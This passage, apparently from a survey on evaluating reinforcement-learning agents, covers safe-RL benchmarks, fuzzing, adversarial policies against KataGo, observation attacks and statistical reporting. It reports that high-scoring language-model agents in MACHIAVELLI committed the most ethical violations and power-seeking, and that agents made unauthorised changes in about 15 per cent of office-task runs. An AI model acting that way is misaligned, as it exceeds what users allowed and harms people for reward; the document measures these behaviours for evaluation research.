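Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared eight methods on a faster successor with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with an allowance of 25. They trained each method with ten seeds for 500 million steps. The table gives five of the methods:

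| Method | Use of the cost in training | Within the allowance (% of 24 settings) | Highest reward among safe methods (number of settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 12 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the weight on cost as it learns | 96 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update to respect the allowance | 83 | 6 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when cost is too high | 71 | 8 |

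The method that most reliably stayed within the allowance seldom earned the most reward, though caution can reduce performance only slightly. In one recorded episode, PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

"Safe" here means that the average cost over 128 test episodes stayed below 25. An agent could pass with a few terrible episodes among many clean ones, or by touching a hazard for 24 steps in every episode. Tomilin and colleagues found safe behaviour much harder to learn from camera images. In five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods they tried, including ordinary PPO, learned anything useful.

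### Labelled acts in text games and offices

A program can't detect a lie or a betrayal with a simple check, as it can a collision in a physics simulation. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) uses text adventure games in which the player's choices are labelled for ethical violations and uses of power. A program can therefore count both while the game awards points for achievements.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) reports that the highest-scoring of its language-model agents also committed the most violations and used the most power. Agents trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern. Adding an instruction to behave well reduced the violations while the score stayed about the same. Some of the harm was therefore unnecessary for earning points, just as Turner and colleagues' agent did not need to destroy the green cells it spared.

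More recent benchmarks apply the method to ordinary computer work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 office tasks and used a fixed program to check for changes that the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the requested goal. They were more common when instructions were unclear, but still occurred in 8.4 per cent of runs on tasks that had clear instructions but contained a trap. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether an agent succeeded by interfering with other useful work on the same machine.

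*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks as measuring safety only. Because these benchmarks do not also score the task, an evaluator cannot use them to tell a careful agent from one that achieves little.

### Which states an agent visits

The measures so far detect particular harms, but an evaluator can also describe an agent's behaviour as a whole by recording which states it visits and how often. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, tested three such measures on up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft. They shrank every screen to 8 by 8 cells with four levels of brightness, then counted how often each reduced image appeared.

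*Input entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where p_i is the share of frames that show image i. It is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often. *Information gain* measures how much the agent's experience reveals about which image follows which action. *Empowerment* measures how strongly the agent's actions influence what it sees next.

The researchers compared input entropy, information gain and empowerment with *human similarity*, defined as the number of images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. Across 26 pairs of agent and game, human similarity correlated more strongly with input entropy (0.89) and information gain (0.79), two measures that ignore reward, than with task reward (0.67). Its correlation with empowerment was 0.66.

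The result is weaker evidence about human-like play than it may seem. Human similarity here depends on which images came up, and input entropy depends on how many did, so the definitions alone produce some correlation. Two players could also see the same images and act differently. The sample includes agents that never moved, which scored lowest on every measure and so strengthen every correlation. Each figure also covers an agent's whole training run, including its early mistakes, and not just the finished policy.

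In Minecraft, an agent that acted at random had the highest input entropy, probably because swinging the camera around produces many different images. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) later applied the three measures to adults, children and agents. Adults scored higher than every type of agent on all three, and children matched the adults on information gain.

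None of these measures detects harm, since an agent that smashes everything it passes may see many different images. Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example for empowerment. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its influence over the world could stay the same even though the sushi was gone. Maps are more informative because they keep the locations. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark based on the shooting game Doom, provides overhead maps of where agents go during training, and an evaluator can compare these with the positions of the hazards.

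### When the record becomes a reward

Whoever writes a measure of harm can overlook things, just as the designer of the reward did. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that each of their performance functions is specific to its own gridworld. SafeLife's safety score counts only green cells, so it did not reflect the suppression of the yellow patterns. The researchers noticed the suppression because they had also measured yellow cells.

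A record also stops being an independent measure of conduct once agents train on it. Leike and colleagues would not count learning from the hidden performance function as progress. Wainwright and Eckersley call it cheating to penalise damage to green cells specifically, because the aim is an agent that avoids side effects nobody has listed.

Gallego's experiment with the gridworlds is a borderline case. After each group of episodes, a language model received its visible rewards and warnings listing the dangerous steps, then wrote rules for its next attempts. It never received the performance scores, but the warnings came from them. In the box environment, models with warnings had a median performance of 43, the best possible. Models that reflected on reward alone scored 35, and one wrote the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction."

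Gallego anticipates the objection that anyone able to produce the warnings could just write the rules, and replies that a reviewer may recognise a dangerous act without being able to explain what the agent should do instead. That is a good reason to use warnings in training, but the performance score is still not an independent test, because the same function supplied both the warnings and the score.

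An independent test would need a harm that the warnings never covered. For example, an evaluator could train the agent with warnings about boxes and then put a vase in its way. There is little reason to assume the agent's caution would carry over. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine safety benchmarks for language models, including MACHIAVELLI, and found that many of the scores were only weakly correlated. The clear exception was three benchmarks that all tested resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

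## Searching for states in which an agent fails

Most of the tests so far began with somebody's guess about what might go wrong, such as a coin in an unusual place or a box stuck in a corner, so they cover only situations their designers thought of. Running the agent from many random starting states requires no such guess, but it finds rare failures slowly. If an agent fails from one starting state in 10,000, finding one failure takes 10,000 random runs on average. An automated search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next test, so it can concentrate on states where failure is likely.

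### Starting an agent on the brink of a mistake

Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, searched for dangerous moments in Super Mario Bros., a platform game in which the player runs to the right and has to survive gaps and enemies. Their method does not require the game's rules or the agent's network. It only has to try actions and find out whether the player finished, died or neither. It works as follows:

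1. *Find a reference run.* The search tries an action, then another from the resulting state, and so on. When the player dies, it goes back to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. It stops when it reaches the goal. The route it found is the reference run, which need not be a good one.
2. *Mark the boundary states.* In a boundary state the player can still survive, but some action may lead to a state from which every policy eventually dies. The last moment to jump before a gap is an example. In practice, the search marks the states on the reference run where it had to come back from a dead end.
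3. *Hand over control.* The tester replays the reference run up to a boundary state, or to a point slightly before or after it, and lets the agent take over.
4. *Apply the verdict rule.* The agent fails if it dies within a fixed number of steps, here 40. The tester repeats each test ten times and reports the proportion of failures.

If actions have random results, the search must repeat each one often enough to see every outcome. To see an outcome of probability p with confidence c, it needs

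$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions, which is 22 for an outcome of probability 0.1 and a confidence of 90 per cent.

The agents were deep Q-networks with different sets of moves. The one that could only run and jump to the right failed 10 per cent of the tests that began exactly at boundary states, while the one with the most moves failed about 38 per cent. Failures were rarest at the early boundary states, which the agents had explored most in training. Tests that began slightly before or after a boundary state also exposed failures at places where the tests that began exactly at the boundary had found none.

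Agents that earned higher reward generally had fewer failures (a correlation of −0.7), but among the lightly trained agents, the safest one earned the least reward. The pass/fail rule may partly explain this exception, because an agent that stands still for 40 steps will often pass.

The reference run continues from each boundary state to the goal, so the tester knows that survival was possible in these tests. Tappler and colleagues also tried every combination of a few actions just before each boundary. Survival may not be possible in those tests, since some combinations could leave the player already falling into a gap.

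The same study used the reference run to measure performance. A program repeatedly altered the run's actions and kept versions that earned high reward or reached new states. The tester then started the agent partway through one of these runs and compared the reward it earned from there with the reward the run earned from the same point. The run's score is known to be attainable from that exact state, and the Amidar experiment had no such score for comparison. Near the start of the level, only the well-trained agent with two moves beat the altered runs.

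### Fuzzing

Altering inputs in this way is a form of *fuzzing*, an established method for testing ordinary software. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes how a fuzzer makes many variants of a few initial inputs, for example by flipping bits, in the hope of crashing the program. When the program is an agent, the input is usually a starting state, and a "crash" is any failure that the tester has defined. A typical fuzzer repeats this loop:

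1. Pick a starting state from a pool.
2. Change it slightly, for instance by moving another car.
3. Run the agent from the new state and record its return and the states it visits.
4. Save the state as a failure if the agent crashes. Otherwise, add it to the pool if the agent earned less than before or did something new.

MDPFuzz, one of the first fuzzers for agents, favours starting states where a small change has a large effect on the return. Its original version also favours runs that are improbable under a statistical model of earlier runs.

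Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing, which they say earlier studies often left out. They used three simulations. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in BipedalWalker a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. CARLA is a realistic driving simulator in which 66 numbers describe each starting state. The agents failed from 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of random starts respectively. Each method ran for 12 hours, five times over. The table gives the average number of distinct failures:

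| Method | What guides it | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | Sensitivity of the return | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | Variety of behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | A generative model of normal runs | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | Novelty | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

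Random testing came second in the two simpler simulations because it spends no time deciding what to try. In BipedalWalker it completed 444,764 tests, compared with 7,413 for SeqDivFuzz. Kang and colleagues argue that guidance matters more in CARLA because it has so many possible starting states. The speed of the simulator probably matters too. CARLA is so slow that every method completed only about 2,000 tests, so the time spent on guidance barely reduced the number of tests. The ranking in CARLA is uncertain, since the standard deviation across the five runs was 55 per cent of the average for MDPFuzz and 68 per cent for QDFuzz.

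Two failures count as distinct if they differ in either the starting state or the path, so thousands of distinct failures may come from one fault. MDPFuzz found the most failures in CARLA, but when Kang and colleagues grouped the failures by behaviour, those from MDPFuzz formed only two groups on average, compared with about six for random testing and about ten for G-Model. The methods also hardly ever found failures from the same initial states, so an agent that does not fail under one fuzzer may still fail under another.

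### Tests that no agent could pass

A fuzzer can easily produce a state in which any agent would fail, such as a car about to hit a wall at full speed, and failure there is no evidence against the agent. A fuzzer that changes 63 numbers at once may produce many such states, too many to check by hand.

To check that success was possible, Kang and colleagues ran a second, more reliable policy from every state in which the tested agent had failed, and counted a failure only if the second policy succeeded. This also excludes solvable states in which both policies fail, so the test misses weaknesses that they share.

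Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to a whole group of policies. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, takes candidate tests from any fuzzer or other search and gives each test x a difficulty score:

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \mathbb{1}[\text{at least one policy passes } x] \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} O(x,\pi_j)$$

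Here m is the number of policies, and O(x, π_j) is 1 if policy π_j fails the test and 0 if it passes. With 15 policies, a test that 14 of them fail scores 14/15, but a test that all 15 fail scores zero, because nobody has shown that it is solvable.

The method sorts tests into a grid and keeps only the hardest one in each cell, because choosing the highest scores alone would produce many near-identical tests. One axis measures how much the policies' observations differ as they continue playing, and the other measures how confident the policies are in their actions.

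Betten and colleagues tried this on simplified versions of Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained more than 100 PPO agents for each game and divided the strongest into two groups, one to select the tests and one of 20 to try them out. An agent failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. The table shows what happened when MDPFuzz generated the candidates by attacking a single agent:

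| Game | Candidates shown to be solvable | Average failure rate of the 20 other agents on one agent's failures | Same, after selection by 15 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 42% | about 47% |
| Breakout | 63% | 24% | about 41% |
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% | 61% |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% | about 94% |

In Space Invaders, no policy passed more than 60 per cent of the candidates, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many of these were unsolvable. Counting every candidate as a fault would have greatly overstated the agent's weakness.

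The grid also made most of the suites more varied. When Betten and colleagues kept the 2,500 hardest tests for Asterix without using the grid, the other agents failed 95 per cent of them, and a single agent accounted for 91 per cent of the passes. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly among the agents. The grid made no such difference in Breakout, the simplest of the games. Adding policies to the selection group made the tests harder, but each extra policy helped less than the one before, while the computation required rose in proportion to the number of policies.

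"Solvable" has a narrow meaning in this study, because a policy passes a test by surviving for ten steps, even if its position is hopeless and it dies on the eleventh. All the policies also came from the same training script, so they may share weaknesses, and the method discards any test that they all fail, even if a different agent could pass it. Selecting tests with agents trained in different ways, or with people, would reduce this risk.

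### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In a two-player game, an opponent can lead the agent into unfamiliar states by making legal moves. These states can arise in ordinary play, whereas a state created by editing the game might never arise. A tester can search for failures by training an opponent to beat the agent.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for states in which KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, fails. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players.

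The adversary learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When planning, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

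A second adversary, trained against the patched program, exploits a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million visits, a search that can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

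Human amateurs beat the adversary, so it is not a strong player. This also shows that the positions that defeat KataGo are solvable, because people can handle them. One of the researchers, an expert at Go, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

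KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) tested this defence and two others. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes neighbouring parts of the board together, with a vision transformer.

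| Defence | Attack trained against it | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, to May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Cyclic positions in training, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
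| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. People can hardly tell these variations apart and find none of them much harder to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. The vision transformer failed too, which suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which the program only faces an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does.

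The defences had some effect. New attacks on the defended programs took more computing, though the separately trained attack in the table still needed less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train its victim. Training on cyclic positions also stopped the original adversary completely, and after each of the nine rounds KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. A benchmark made from the original adversary's games would therefore have shown the problem as solved, and a new search against each defended version was needed to show that it was not.

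Training an opponent takes a lot of compute, and some later methods search for difficult settings without one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which collects a varied set of situations where agents do badly in multiplayer games, without further training.

### Disturbing what the agent observes

Unlike a Go opponent, many attacks leave the game alone and slightly falsify the agent's observation. The simplest common method computes

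$$\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{o}\, L(\pi, o)\big)$$

Here o is the true observation, õ is the false one, and ε limits the size of the change. L is a loss that measures error in the policy's output, and its gradient shows whether to raise or lower each number in the observation to increase that error. A failure under this attack shows that the agent is vulnerable to tampering or faulty sensors, but not how it would act in an unfamiliar state that it observed correctly.

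Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a library for such tests in *RoAd-RL*. They tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, using six agents across a spacecraft-landing game and a motorway simulation. The score is the agent's average performance over several sizes of disturbance, divided by its undisturbed performance. The strongest attack on one landing agent reduced its score to 0.59, and averaging the last three observations as a defence raised it to 0.75. Other defences did more harm than the attacks. One motorway agent scored 1.00 under attack with no defence, but about 0.16 with a detector that replaces suspicious observations.

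An agent can score highly in this benchmark without being robust. Another motorway agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence, but an agent that ignored its observations and always took the same action would get the same score.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of disturbances. It provides more than 60 tasks, mostly in robotics, in which a tester can disturb the agent's observations, its actions, the reward or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or chosen to do harm, and they can occur during training or only afterwards. Tests that change the environment, such as by strengthening gravity or lengthening a robot's torso, are closer to the edited Atari games than to the attacks in RoAd-RL. Disturbing the reward only after training tests very little, because a trained policy usually doesn't receive the reward.

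### What a found failure proves

A saved failure proves that the agent can fail, and anyone can replay it if the tester records the starting state and the random seed. One failure from a solvable state is enough to refute a claim that an agent always avoids collisions, or that a superhuman Go program never makes a mistake an amateur could avoid.

Searching for failures does not show how often the agent will fail in use, because that depends on how often dangerous states arise, and the search deliberately makes them common. With the same agent in CARLA, 15 per cent of MDPFuzz's tests ended in failure, compared with 7 per cent of random tests. Similarly, the Mario agent's 38 per cent failure rate applies to states close to danger, not to a normal game. The frequency of failure can also change while the agent stays the same. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited KataGo's cyclic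 weakness during about three years of use by players. Once the attack was public, people used it to beat several leading programs.

For the same reason, a fall in the number of failures found does not necessarily mean the agent has become safer. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on the failures each method had found, then repeated the search. After retraining on failures from random testing, another 12 hours of random testing found 4,044 failures, down from 4,399. But the agent's failure rate on a separate set of 1,000 random starts rose from 1.6 to 2.6 per cent. Retraining on the failures CureFuzz had found increased the number that random testing found by 48 per cent.

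A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an agent has no failure states, because the search may have failed. Random samples, by contrast, can put an upper bound on a failure rate. In nine rounds of Go training, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them, but the adversary from the last round beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

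A suite built from one agent's failures also cannot show whether that agent is better or worse than another. Suppose that agents A and B each fail from 2 per cent of starting states, with no overlap. A scores zero and B scores 100 per cent on a suite built from A's failures, and the scores are reversed on a suite built from B's. The Breakout results come close to this, since agents of similar strength failed only 24 per cent of the tests that MDPFuzz had built from one agent's failures.

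Selecting tests with a group of policies makes the comparison fairer, as long as none of the agents being compared belongs to the group. Another option is to search against each agent separately, using the same method and the same amount of computing. The Go studies also report how much computing a successful attack needed as a share of what was used to train the victim. This measure puts agents with different weaknesses on a common scale, but each figure is only an upper limit on the computing needed, because a better search might find an attack that needs less.

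## Choosing baselines and sample sizes

Even on a fair set of tests, a score means little on its own. An agent that passes 60 per cent of the tests may be doing well if good players pass 65 per cent, or little better than chance if random button presses pass 55 per cent. The score might also change with another 50 runs, or with another agent trained in the same way.

### Reference players

A random player's score shows how many points an agent can earn without skill. Without this baseline, an evaluator may mistake those points for skill, as would have happened with Keshari's PPO agents on unseen Heist levels. But random play is easy to beat, so an evaluator who suspects a particular habit should also test a player that has only that habit, like the program in CoinRun that only moved or jumped right.

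Using an agent trained directly on the test condition as a baseline helps avoid blaming other agents for missing reward that was never available. As in Amidar, though, the baseline's score is only a lower bound on what is possible. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in cooperative games, such baseline agents might set a better bound if they shared reward within their group.

A planner with access to the rules, like the one in Overcooked, helps expose tests that are impossible or badly written. But it may use facts that the agent cannot observe. Its success then shows that the test can be solved with those facts, but the test may be impossible for an agent that only sees the screen.

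People are the best check on a claim that an edit makes a game easier, although they bring knowledge from outside the game and differ from one another. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that can process images with two postgraduate students on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The student who had never seen the games completed 55 per cent of the tasks, and the one who had studied the rules and practised the controls completed 77 per cent. The best model completed 21 per cent, so the models were probably well below most people of this kind. The 22-point gap between the students could reflect practice or just a difference in talent.

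The main results of *GameWorld* do not include a random player, which makes some of its scores hard to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues measured both completed tasks and progress, meaning how far a model got towards each task's target. In the running games, such as Temple Run 2, all 18 combinations of model and control method made between 49 and 56 per cent progress, and small open models came close to the leading commercial ones. If random key presses also reached about 50 per cent, these scores would be almost no evidence of skill.

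### Runs, seeds and test states

Suppose that a group of PPO agents averages 60 points on a set of tests. A repeat of the experiment could give a different average because the game or the policy is partly random, because new training seeds produce different agents, or because the evaluator picks easier or harder test states. If the evaluator trains n agents, picks q states and runs every agent m times in every state, the variance of the average is roughly

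$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{state}}^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{nqm}$$

Each σ is the standard deviation due to one source. The formula ignores the possibility that a particular agent struggles with a particular state.

If the standard deviation is 10 points between agents trained with different seeds, 15 between states and 20 between runs, then running one agent 100 times in each of ten states gives a standard error of 11.1 points. Running ten agents twice in each of 50 states also takes 1,000 runs, but reduces the standard error to 3.9 points.

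Running the single agent a million times would barely help, because m appears only in the last term. The extra runs measure that agent more precisely but contain no information about what another seed would have produced. This need not matter to someone who has bought one trained agent, but a claim about PPO as a training method cannot rest on one seed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Relying on extra runs is tempting because running a trained agent takes far less compute than training another.

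In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured how Atari scores vary between training seeds and within a single trained agent. They trained agents with ten seeds for each of three methods in five games, then had every agent play its game 100 times. In one case, all ten agents had similar spreads of scores, so a difference between seeds after a few plays could easily have come from variation within each agent. In Space Invaders, the scores had two peaks only when pooled across agents. In Q\*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents had two peaks, and the overall average of 2,425 points was among the least common scores.

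PPO averaged 209.3 points in Breakout with a standard error of only 3.2, but its scores in individual games covered nearly the whole range available on the first level. If the standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game's score was about 100 points.

This variation also biases results upward when researchers train several agents and report the best. If ten agents all truly average 200 points, with a standard deviation of 100 per game, and each plays 30 games, the highest of the ten averages will be about 228. Clary and colleagues recommend several corrections, the simplest of which is to test the chosen agent again on new games.

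A researcher who trains agents on only a few seeds can easily miss a serious problem. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on a pendulum swing-up task, and 30 per cent of the runs failed. At that rate, a researcher who trained three agents would see no failures about a third of the time, and one who trained ten would see none about 3 per cent of the time. Tosch and colleagues found such a problem in Breakout, where one training seed produced an agent that failed in every trial.

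Large differences between methods can still be clear. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained DQN and its refinement Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. Both methods varied considerably from seed to seed, but Rainbow's near-worst runs generally beat DQN's near-best.

Ouyang and colleagues ran four combinations of model and control method through all of *GameWorld* ten times, and the standard deviation of overall progress was between 0.5 and 1.1 points. They warn against overstating small differences. The top two models in one category scored 41.9 and 40.6, and a single rerun of each might reverse their order if they vary as much as the models in the repeated tests. The ten reruns measure only chance variation on the same 170 tasks, and a different set of tasks might also change the ranking.

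### What 50 runs can establish

If an agent passes 30 of 50 runs, its estimated pass rate is 0.6, and the usual 95 per cent interval is

$$0.6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.6 \pm 0.14$$

An agent that passes 30 of 50 trials could plausibly have a true pass rate of between 46 and 74 per cent. A second agent that passes 35 of 50 is not clearly better, because the difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points.

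This formula fails when an agent passes every run, since it then gives an interval of zero width. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate f that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of 50 clean runs:

$$(1-f)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

An agent that completes 50 runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 6 per cent. After n runs without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such runs.

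Both calculations require independent runs. If the game and the policy are deterministic, 50 runs from one starting state are identical. The limit also applies only to the kind of state the evaluator sampled.

The same arithmetic applies to training seeds. If three agents trained with different seeds all behave well, as many as 63 per cent of seeds could still produce agents that behave badly. With ten well-behaved agents, the upper limit is 26 per cent. In *JAXtari*, three seeds per game were enough for Delfosse and colleagues to show that agents often do badly on edited games, because the drops in performance were large and occurred in many games. That number would be far too few to show that a new method reliably prevents such drops.

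### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, objected that most published comparisons gave a mean or median score and ignored the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of training runs. They recommended the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals, which Delfosse and colleagues use for the edited Atari games. For n scores in ascending order, the interquartile mean is

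$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(j)}, \qquad k = \lfloor n/4 \rfloor$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, with nine seeds, the interquartile mean discards the two best and the two worst and averages the other five. With only three seeds, it discards none and equals the ordinary average.

A *bootstrap interval* estimates how much a statistic would change if someone repeated the experiment:

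1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the drawn scores.
3. Do this a few thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

In the *stratified* version, the software draws runs separately within each game, so each game keeps its original number of runs. If the claim is about a training method, the software should draw whole agents rather than single games. Otherwise, 90 games played by three agents would count as 90 independent pieces of evidence about the method.

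*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data than Student's t, an older method that assumes roughly bell-shaped scores. Having only three scores is a particular problem for the bootstrap because resampling them gives just ten different combinations, none of which contains a score outside the observed range. If all three agents happened to learn the task, resampling would not reveal that other seeds fail.

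Tanaka and Mahmood stress that even a good interval of this kind measures uncertainty about the average, not how much individual agents vary. With enough seeds, the interval becomes very narrow, but the next agent is as likely to fail as before.

### When the worst quarter matters

Discarding extreme results makes sense when a researcher wants to know how a method typically performs. Safety questions are often about the results that this discards. Here are invented scores for two methods, with eight seeds each:

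| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 82 | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75 |
| Mean | 57.1 | 71.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 0 | 68.5 |
| Worst result | 0 | 68 |
| Share of agents above 50 | 75% | 100% |

A is the better method by the interquartile mean, although a quarter of its agents are useless. The result would be the same if those two agents had scored −1,000. On pass/fail tests, the interquartile mean is perfect whenever fewer than a quarter of the results are failures.

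In *SUN* (2026), which presents a method for reaching novel states, one version of the method came second by interquartile mean but fifth by median because it collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes. The median was probably more sensitive to these seeds because such comparisons usually average the seeds within each environment before taking the median across environments, so a few bad seeds lower the averages for those mazes. *SUN* treats the interquartile mean's insensitivity to bad seeds as an advantage, which is reasonable for measuring typical performance but not for someone about to rely on a single trained agent.

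The mean of the worst results has a standard name, *conditional value at risk*. For a fraction α, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le q_\alpha\right]$$

where q_α is the score that a fraction α of results fall below. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) applies it separately to agents from different training runs and to repeated runs of one fixed policy. A low value in the first case is a warning that training sometimes produces a bad agent, and in the second that a particular agent sometimes has a bad run. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses measures of this kind for agents that defend computer networks.

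*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst result, the mean of the worst 20 per cent, the share of runs above a threshold, and an interval for the ordinary mean. The worst result tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so agents can be compared fairly only if they have the same number of runs. The mean of the worst 20 per cent varies less, but with ten runs it is still an average of only two.

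### Combining tests into one score

An overall score is a weighted average of test results, even if nobody chose the weights. Some games in *JAXtari* have many more ready-made edits than others, so a plain average over edits would give those games the most weight. Averaging within each game first removes this imbalance, but the choice of games still affects the result. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods in Melting Pot, and V-MPO had the highest average. All three did about equally well in games that mix cooperation and competition, but V-MPO was ahead in purely competitive ones. A suite with fewer competitive games might not have had a clear winner.

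Leibo and colleagues rescaled the returns on each test so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. Adding one very strong agent to the comparison therefore lowers the other agents' scores, even though their behaviour has not changed. Scaling returns against fixed reference players avoids this problem.

Averaging also lets success on one test offset failure on another. An agent that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth scores 90 per cent, and so does an agent that passes each test nine times out of ten. If the tenth test checks whether a delivery robot stops for a child, the two agents are not equally good. An evaluator who knows how often each situation will arise and how much harm a failure would do can weight the tests accordingly. Usually nobody knows this, so it is safer to report every test separately and set a minimum pass rate for the critical ones.

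Reporting results separately makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator compares two equally good agents on 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests.

### After publication

A published suite can lose its value even if nobody cheats. If developers try 50 versions of a method and keep the one with the highest score, that score is biased upward, as it was for the researcher who picked the best of ten Breakout agents. Developers may also train on the tests directly, and a high score then shows little beyond skill at those tests. This happened when KataGo was trained against the original cyclic attack.

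Keeping some tests private prevents developers from training on them, but outsiders then cannot check whether the hidden tests are sound, and the organisers have to run everyone's agents themselves. Each published score also gives developers some information about the hidden tests, so the organisers need to limit how often a team can submit. Publishing a sample of similar tests at least lets others judge the design.

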